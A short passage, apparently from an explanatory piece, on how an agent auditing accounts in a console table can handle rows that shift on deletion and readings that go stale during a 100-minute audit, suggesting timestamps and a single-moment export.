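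Sorting the table by creation date, oldest first, puts new accounts at the end, but deletions still move the rows. The agent can also collect all the account numbers before it opens any details pages, then check the table again afterward for numbers it missed.

The finished list also mixes information from different times. At 15 seconds per account, the audit takes 100 minutes, so someone whose account the agent read early may sign in before the audit ends. Recording the time of each reading lets the reviewer see how old it is. If the console can export all the accounts and their sign-in dates as of a single moment, the export avoids both this problem and the missing rows.
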